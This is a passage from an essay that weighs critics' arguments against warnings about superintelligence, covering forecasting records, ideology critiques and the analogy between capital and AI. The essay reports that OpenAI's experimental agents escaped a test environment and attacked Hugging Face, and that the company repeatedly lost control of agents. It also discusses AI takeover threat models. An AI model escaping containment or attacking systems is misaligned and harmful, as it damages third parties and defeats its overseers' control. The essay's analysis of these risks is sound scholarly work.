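The ban therefore applies better to the promises about AI than to the warnings. Barkett (2026) compares two essays from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Barkett finds that both men disclaim a prophet's authority while exercising it, and make AGI's arrival look like the natural next step in human history.

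Refusing to look ahead also has a drawback. In his 2026 essay *Marx va avoir raison* ("Marx Will Be Proved Right"), the French philosopher Frédéric Lordon introduces AI as something new that people had not seen coming, although some people had been discussing it since the 1960s.

### Fate or choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. The fullest recent accusation that AI forecasters are determinists is in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). This is advocacy, not research, because it was written to justify the priorities of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns for public control of algorithms. The paper says that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus.

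Loi and colleagues describe how people in the debate first suppose that superintelligence has a certain chance of arriving, then treat that supposition as fixed and fit every policy around it. In their account, superintelligence ought to be treated as one of several outcomes that a society can promote or avoid. As a result of the supposition, people discuss how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming", and nobody asks which AI systems the public wants or who should build them.

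Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, explain why the idea that AGI is inevitable persists. Companies can change the promised date without giving up the promise. A local setback, such as a delayed data centre, becomes a reason to invest more. And if AGI is certain to arrive, the only remaining question is whether "the good guys" get there first.

The best evidence for this objection comes from earlier forecasts about jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were vulnerable to machine learning. According to Benanav (2025), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, the OECD reworked the method and got about 14 percent, and by 2020 employment had grown in most of the occupations that had looked most exposed. Benanav blames the method. The forecasters asked experts which tasks a machine could do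 in principle, and typically counted an occupation as lost if more than half its tasks qualified. They ignored the cost of installing the machines, how employers bundle tasks into jobs, and how unions and governments respond. With industrial robots, for instance, programming and maintenance typically cost three times as much as the robot.

Benanav's history is a good reason to doubt anyone who infers social effects directly from technical ability, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of that ability.

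The charge of determinism also doesn't fit the argument about superintelligence, which is conditional: if developers keep building more capable systems, and if their methods don't reliably control what those systems pursue, people may lose control. This is the kind of conditional statement that Horkheimer attributed to traditional theory. Anyone who makes this argument can consistently add that governments should prevent one of the conditions.

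Two of Loi and colleagues' examples have this form. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that for business to go on as usual, current trends in AI "must effectively grind to a halt". That leaves open whether somebody will halt them. Loi and colleagues also cite a 2023 Time article, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development altogether, as a pessimistic kind of determinism. But nobody campaigns to stop something they consider inevitable. The charge of determinism fits company leaders much better when they call the technology dangerous and unstoppable and conclude that they should build it first.

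A single published probability can hide a political choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040 under present policy, and a 10 percent chance if the major powers sign a treaty limiting the computing power used for training. She gives the treaty a 20 percent chance. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 percent. A reader who sees only the 50 percent can't tell that she thinks a treaty would cut the chance to a sixth. A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends asking forecasters how their answers would change under different policies. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it.

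### Predictions that attract money

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers then began to plan around that rate, because any firm that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Moore himself later called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

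Critics think forecasts of AGI work in the same way. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of a technology that will transform society is central to the companies' pitch to investors. The companies spend the money on chips and data centres, which they use to produce better models, and these seem to confirm the forecast. In *Awaiting the Crash?*, which New Left Review published in English, Lordon calls the boom a collective belief and estimates that Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Meta and Amazon have put $1.9 trillion into it since 2020. Vertesi and colleagues add that so much spending may make AI too big to fail, even if individual companies go under.

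Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, asks why hype about artificial general intelligence has lasted so long. Ordinary technological hype concerns a product that people can soon try, so disappointment follows quickly. In what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype", the promise is that the technology will transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Hardly anything that happens now could disprove that promise, so investors can go on believing it.

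People who warn about superintelligence have also helped the effort to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is even partly right, the most famous opponent of superintelligence helped to found two of the companies that are trying to build it. Anyone who publicises the danger has to consider whether the publicity will speed up development again.

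But explaining how a prediction comes true doesn't show that it is false. If investors who believe in superintelligence pay for the computers that produce it, the resulting machine will be just as dangerous as one that nobody had predicted. Belief is also not enough by itself, because whether money can produce a technology depends partly on facts that investors don't control. Vertesi and colleagues note that the technology industry tried and failed to bring about a future of cryptocurrency and the metaverse before it turned to AI.

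Some predictions also lead people to prevent what was predicted. In the 1970s and 1980s, chemists warned that certain refrigerants would destroy much of the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the worst losses did not occur. People who warn about superintelligence hope for a similar response. Critics' predictions can affect policy too, since a legislator who expects AI to stall has little reason to regulate more powerful systems. Sarma and colleagues mention this risk of complacency alongside the risk of hype.

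### Opinions in numerical form

Loi and colleagues accuse forecasters of false precision. They write that expected value theory works best with objective probabilities, such as the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses. Nobody can observe such a frequency for superintelligence, and the probabilities researchers report are usually personal judgements collected by polling experts.

There is good evidence that these judgements are unstable. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Slow adoption seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Rewording the same question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions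 about the arrival of AI and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

The probabilities in these forecasts are opinions, so a figure as precise as 7.3 percent would be absurd. But critics who avoid numbers still have to judge how likely things are. Loi and colleagues argue that violations of human rights could erode democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating, which could leave humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. They consider this pathway to the collapse of civilisation "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI. That judgement compares two probabilities, and stating it in words doesn't make it better founded than a numerical estimate.

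A number at least allows other people to check the forecaster afterwards. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) answered questions about future threats. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The 2.3 percent forecast scores 0.977², or about 0.95, and the 8.6 percent forecast scores about 0.84, both of which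 are very poor. Someone who had only called the event "speculative" would have been just as wrong, but nobody could have measured the error.

Loi and colleagues worry more about how people use the numbers. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On this view, if extinction would prevent the lives of virtually infinite future generations, even a 1 percent chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. The objection is limited but sound, because if the future is large enough, a one-in-a-billion chance would also outweigh every present harm, and nobody can tell that chance from zero.

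However, the case for taking superintelligence seriously can be made without counting those future generations. About 8 billion people are alive now, and a 1 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. If the chance is a hundredth of that, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives, more than malaria takes in a year. If it is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and other problems should come first. Because the expected loss is proportional to the probability, a tiny chance can't outweigh everything else.

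AlgorithmWatch prefers to reason from rights, which a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh. The problem remains, though, because a company that exposes everyone to a 1 percent chance of death without asking them is hard to defend under a theory of rights, perhaps harder than under a theory that lets cheaper medicine offset the deaths.

### How the critics' own forecasts have fared

Critical theorists and their allies also make predictions about AI. Their predictions from 2023 to 2025 were mostly about model collapse, a stall in progress and a financial crash. The examples below are well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

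In February 2023 the academic Jathan Sadowski coined the term "Habsburg AI" for a system that trains so heavily on other systems' output that it becomes "an inbred mutant" (Making Science Public, *‘Habsburg AI’*, 2026). When researchers described model collapse the following year, he told the news agency AFP that his term had "aged very well" (The Guardian Nigeria, *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*). In a May 2025 talk, *Empire Model Collapse*, Pasquinelli (2025) went further and blamed model collapse for troubles that language models already had. AI reached gold-medal standard in mathematics two months later, and Pasquinelli repeated his claim that November.

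Sadowski can fairly reply that he only forecast what would happen if a system trained on too much machine-made text, and that developers have avoided doing so. But people who warn about superintelligence can defend their forecasts in the same way.

Predictions that AI progress would stall have done badly. In June 2025 Benanav wrote that neural networks "fail at basic reasoning tasks" and face "hard limits" in their capacity to learn. The economist Servaas Storm argued in a 2025 working paper that the industry had reached "peak GenAI" and that returns from more chips and data centres were diminishing rapidly. Models' achievements in programming and mathematics over the following year are strong evidence against both claims.

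The predicted crash is harder to judge. Storm wrote that the bubble was about to burst, and Benanav that it "will inevitably burst". Benanav's claim is odd because in the same essay he rejects deterministic forecasts and insists that the future remains open. He gave no date, so his forecast is as hard to refute as the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves criticises.

Lordon was more specific, naming in July 2026 several events that might set off a crash, among them a failed stock market launch by an AI company. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's launch on 19 November was the largest on record, and Fortune reported that by 4 December its shares were about 45 percent above the offer price. But Lordon's doubts about the market had some basis. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

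A crash now would probably slow the training of larger models, but it would not settle whether superintelligence can be built. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 ruined many investors and delayed some projects, but the internet kept growing. Lordon's essay in New Left Review unintentionally illustrates the difference between commercial and technical success. He joked that not everyone needs an AI to write a thesis on the psychoanalyst Lacan or prove the Riemann hypothesis. He may be right about demand, but Claude helped prove the hypothesis four months later.

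### How the forecasters have fared

People who forecast AI for a living have made different mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, they mostly underestimated AI progress. Experts gave the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

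Forecasters who expect rapid progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. They predicted that the best model would solve 40 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7 percent. They were worse at predicting effects on society. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. This fits Benanav's point that the social effects of a technology don't follow from what it can do, although here the commercial effects were larger than predicted.

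The best-known scenario of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Extrapolating from that rate and allowing for slower growth in computing power, it put the same transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project was assessing its own scenario, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had considered the scenario too fast, also found many of its predictions "scarily close" a year later.

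Forecasters' dates for AGI change considerably. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that only one of the people it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A critic may reasonably question the value of a date if it depends so heavily on the last few months' news.

A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 was very uncertain about when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of it happening by 2050. Together these figures imply a chance of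 roughly 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with 2047 as the middle year.

The panel may still be too cautious. It also predicted the longest software task, measured in hours of an expert's time, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

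Forecasts still differed widely in late 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said on 13 November that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

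All these dates are predictions of what AI will be able to do, and accuracy in predicting capabilities is a poor guide to who is right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

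## Is the talk of superintelligence itself an ideology?

Some critics are less concerned with whether forecasts of superintelligence are accurate than with how the forecasts benefit the people who make them. They say that talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money, influence governments and avoid questions about the harm they already cause. If so, the talk is ideological in Geuss's functional sense. Several critics also conclude that the warnings are false, but this doesn't follow and needs separate evidence.

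### Habermas's three claims

*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) makes the most explicit case. It starts from Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once. Suppose a neighbour asks you to move your car because the tree above it is about to fall. She claims that the tree really is unstable (truth), that she believes this and isn't just after the parking space (truthfulness), and that norms you both accept entitle her to ask (rightness). If any of these claims fails, you can reject the request as strategic, an attempt to get her way by something other than a better argument.

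Westerstrand and colleagues apply this test to what they call the Existential Threat Argument, which holds that an AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls it. They conclude that the argument fails on truth, truthfulness and rightness.

But the claims can also fail separately. Your neighbour may want the parking space, and the tree may still be about to fall.

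### Conscious or merely capable?

Westerstrand and colleagues dispute the belief in superintelligence, which they trace to reductionism, the view that physics ultimately explains everything, including the mind. They borrow an objection from the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who think it is a fallacy to say that a part does what only the whole can do. On this view, a person needs a brain to see and reason, but the brain itself does neither. Westerstrand and colleagues add that some things have no physical explanation at all, such as the financial crisis of 2008, which nobody could explain in terms of particles. Following Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, they hold that thinking belongs to an embodied being who lives among others, and they find "illogicalities" in the idea of a machine more intelligent than us.

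This argument treats consciousness and intelligence as the same thing. Even if it is right about consciousness, Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that outperforms people at tasks such as planning and persuasion, and that machine need not be conscious. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. A submarine can threaten a navy's ships however that question is answered.

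The financial crisis is also an awkward example, because it ruined people whether or not physics could explain it. The fallacy that Bennett and Hacker describe is at most a reason not to say that a network's weights plan an attack. It doesn't limit what the whole system, including its tools, memory and internet connection, can do. Westerstrand and colleagues also see little hope of building a mind by a "top-down, formalist approach", but that phrase describes programs whose rules people write, not language models.

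They concede that the debate about the mind is open, and that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. They attribute this danger to humans, not machines. The humans would certainly be to blame, but before handing over the weapons they would face the alignment problem, because they would need to know whether the system will do what they expect.

### Motives and norms

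The evidence against the speakers' truthfulness is mostly about who benefits from their claims. Altman warned of extinction while running a company that was trying to build the kind of AI he warned about. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause while apparently investing in his own AI company. OpenAI publicly called for regulation but lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations in September 2023 that there was an "expert consensus" about the risk of extinction, though many experts disagreed. His government wanted to make Britain an AI superpower and had put a technology investor in charge of its AI taskforce.

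These facts show that the speakers had a motive to exaggerate, but not that they did. Westerstrand and colleagues partly accept this, writing that some people probably believe what they say and that only limited conclusions are possible without access to a speaker's motives. Yet their conclusion refers to the "untruthfulness of the proponents" without that qualification. Even if Altman were insincere, he would be repeating an argument that Bostrom made in earnest, and his insincerity would not make the argument wrong.

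Westerstrand and colleagues' objections on rightness concern whose norms the argument relies on. They note that people who warn of extinction usually call for regulation in the Western legal tradition, while low-paid workers in Kenya who classified data for ChatGPT had no say in the rules. That is a fair complaint about who governs AI, but extinction would kill Kenyans too, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. They also object that the argument depends on longtermism, which few non-utilitarians would accept. Some versions do depend on it, but the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for concern.

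### An apparatus of power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the charge of ideology without relying on philosophy of mind. In Noema, he calls talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and very little regulation. Meanwhile, he writes, the public forgets the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device monitors bathroom breaks, and Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis where Musk's AI company releases nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde into the air.

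O'Sullivan's most telling example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave with him, Microsoft offered them all jobs, and he was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that superintelligence rhetoric serves power but that companies set it aside when it conflicts with profit. The episode does suggest that companies usually put profit first. But the conclusion is hard to refute, because it fits whether a company uses the rhetoric or ignores it.

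He is more generous than his headline phrases suggest, and credits the early theorists of superintelligence with clarifying questions of control. His proposals include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence have asked for both, so their warnings can support his programme as well as Altman's.

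Bareis and colleagues argue that the warnings are already producing "political lock-in effects". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models.

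That is evidence of influence, but lock-in means that a policy is hard to reverse, and several of these policies weren't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, one of O'Sullivan's main examples, in January 2025. Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but nearly the opposite happened. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto treats "existential risk" as a slogan of technology's enemies, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

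### Prophecy and ancestry

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about superintelligence to religious prophecy and finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of suffering, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

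A story's shape is poor evidence about whether it is true. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and asteroids do hit the earth. The list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would survive to record it. The list is a good reason to distrust predictions based on scripture, such as the numbers in the Book of Daniel, but a prediction based on how developers train a model needs a different rebuttal. The six stages also combine different people's stories. Yudkowsky's ends with everyone dead, and the utopia comes from optimists such as Ray Kurzweil.

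Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would be saved. Mind uploading and colonies on other planets would go first to people who can pay for them, and a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly could still leave everyone else worse off.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace these ideas to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will transform human beings, or spread them or their successors through space. Rationalism here means the online community around Yudkowsky, and effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. Gebru and Torres connect all seven to twentieth-century eugenics.

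This history helps to explain who funded the early research and which futures the researchers found attractive. Using it to argue that the danger is unreal would commit the genetic fallacy. The argument would also be incomplete, because the worry has other sources. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we didn't really intend. We also can't infer what someone wants done from their membership of the bundle, which includes both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it.

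### The record up to November 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, shares the view that talk of existential risk is an "ideological distraction", but he also tests Good's and Bostrom's argument by comparing each step with what happened between 2023 and 2025. He reports that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by an AI system, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction. Humans had conceived every major new design, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without any sudden acceleration.

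He adds that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored out of 100, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already scoring around 90, so their gains on the test had to shrink, however fast they were improving at other things.

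El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical. How much more depends on when the theory predicts an explosion. If you gave the theory a 20 percent chance of being true, and it implied a 50 percent chance of an explosion by now, the absence of one would lower your estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. But Good predicted an explosion only after machines became better than people at designing machines. Until then, there would be no explosion whether he was right or wrong, so your estimate should stay at 20 percent.

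Later events have changed some of El Louadi's findings:

- **Self-improvement.** *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI now helps to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. The process Good described has partly begun, but the explosion has not happened. Researchers also disagree about whether it will, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).
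- **Autonomous action.** In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
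- **Lethal misalignment.** This finding still stands. The agents attacked computers, not people, and OpenAI regained control of them.

El Louadi allowed for such changes when he wrote that his data did not rule out "future acceleration", but his ranking of risks is less flexible. He classes job losses and concentrated power as observable risks and misalignment as a speculative one, and asks governments to focus on the observable risks. But a speculative risk can become observable within a year, and a government that waits until then will have little time to prepare.

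### Does the talk distract from present harms?

The charge that the warnings distract people became prominent in June 2023, when a Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of the seven writers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

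In Swoboda and colleagues' version, the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, it helps companies steer the discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

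They find the evidence weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives have dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing risks down. And in 2024 Newsom signed laws against deepfakes while vetoing the bill about catastrophes, which suggests that talk of catastrophe had not distracted him from present harms.

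Swoboda and colleagues go too far in saying that no evidence links talk of superintelligence to investment, since Altman himself credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding. The comparison with other industries also has a weakness, because an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, whereas a tobacco company gains nothing by calling its cigarettes deadly. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that there can be some trade-off. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with limited staff has to choose between the two.

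Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how talk of existential risk from AI affects ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

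The items about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity for such harms by 0.18 points. The closest result to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

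This is good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, research funders and parliaments, which have a fixed number of pages, grants and days in session. O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about these institutions. He points out that Biden's executive order mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. Testing his claim would require following budgets and legislation over several years and estimating what governments would have done about present harms without the warnings.

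### What the warnings cost

If executives warn of extinction because it benefits their companies, the warnings should do those companies more good than harm. In 2026 the harm became easier to see. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

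Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies themselves. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It then comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

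The complaint also cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote this about ten months before OpenAI launched, when he had no such product to sell, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he also said that year that great companies would be created before the world ended.

Anthropic's warning to investors is harder to dismiss as marketing. In the documents for its stock market launch, it said that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so their incentive is to be thorough rather than to impress. But the same motive can lead lawyers to include remote dangers.

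A plan to slow down is equally ambiguous. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that in September, users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". Such an agreement would appeal both to companies that feared their own products, since none of them could safely slow down alone, and to companies that wanted to spend less on competing with one another.

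Executives may now become more careful about what they say. That wouldn't show whether they meant their earlier warnings, because a lawyer would advise sincere and insincere executives alike to keep quiet.

### Function and truth

Whose interests a warning serves depends largely on the conclusion the speaker draws from it. The warning that this technology could kill everyone serves a company that concludes it should build the technology first, but the same warning is now used in a lawsuit against that company to argue that nobody should build it. Scepticism can serve interests too. Nick Clegg, one of the sceptics whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta was building large models and had an obvious interest in avoiding rules about their future dangers. By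 the standard that Westerstrand and colleagues apply to Altman, Clegg's sincerity would also be in doubt, and this would tell us just as little about whether he was right.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separates the question of whose interests talk of rogue AI serves from the question of whether it is true. He announced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the complaint, he says that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoked fantasies of rogue AI, when the attack was foreseeable and the company had tested dangerous models without proper oversight. On this account, the science-fiction story excuses the people responsible. But Bonta does not conclude that the loss of control was imaginary, and he calls better control of the most capable models "a real and urgent concern".

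Most of the critics' evidence has no bearing on whether developers could control a superintelligence. Altman's motives, the lineage of effective altruism and the resemblance to the Book of Revelation would be the same either way. El Louadi's record is relevant, and in late 2025 it was a reasonable ground for doubting that a catastrophe was near. It is a weaker ground now that agents have escaped from their developers' control, although their escape doesn't show that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe. People can only find out whether it would by studying the systems.

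## Could critical theory take in the alignment problem?

A theorist who regards talk of superintelligence as ideology may still find the alignment problem useful, because critical theorists have long studied systems that pursue an end nobody chose. Marx described capital as such a system. Recent critics ask whose wishes an AI system serves, and alignment researchers have to ask that too. In 2025 some alignment researchers published an argument about AI and power that a trade union could have made.

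### Capital as a machine

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx concluded that value becomes an "automatic subject" ("automatically active character" in the older English translation) when it circulates as it does for a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes is done once she has the clothes, but the merchant has no such stopping point, since £110 can grow just as £100 could.

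Neither the merchant nor Blix and Glimmer's oil directors can easily stop. The result looks a lot like Bostrom's machine, since no amount of profit is enough and a firm has to stay in business to make any.

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and keeps improving itself until strawberry fields cover the earth. Chiang, a science fiction writer, had wondered why a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would never question whether its goal was good. Then he noticed that corporations also pursue their goals without such questioning. The people who run them could question those goals, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his claim that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil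 in their own image". The same month, another science fiction writer, Charlie Stross, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs", as Boing Boing (2017) reports.

Dominic Leggett developed the comparison into a theory in a 2021 conference paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes the paper's description of corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett writes that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a company to harm people if doing so serves its shareholders' interest. Anyone who accepts that corporate capitalism is already a superintelligence can also say that Good's intelligence explosion has happened, as firms spent their profits on better machines and better firms, and that the world economy is the result.

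That stretches the word "explosion". An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, which has given people time to pass factory acts and form unions. The comparison also doesn't show that nobody will build a superintelligent AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares Chiang's reasoning to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars are the real ones.

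The analogy between firms and AI systems fails mainly because firms consist of people, who can refuse, leak and strike, while an AI system has no employees inside it who might object. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, although other contractors took over the work.

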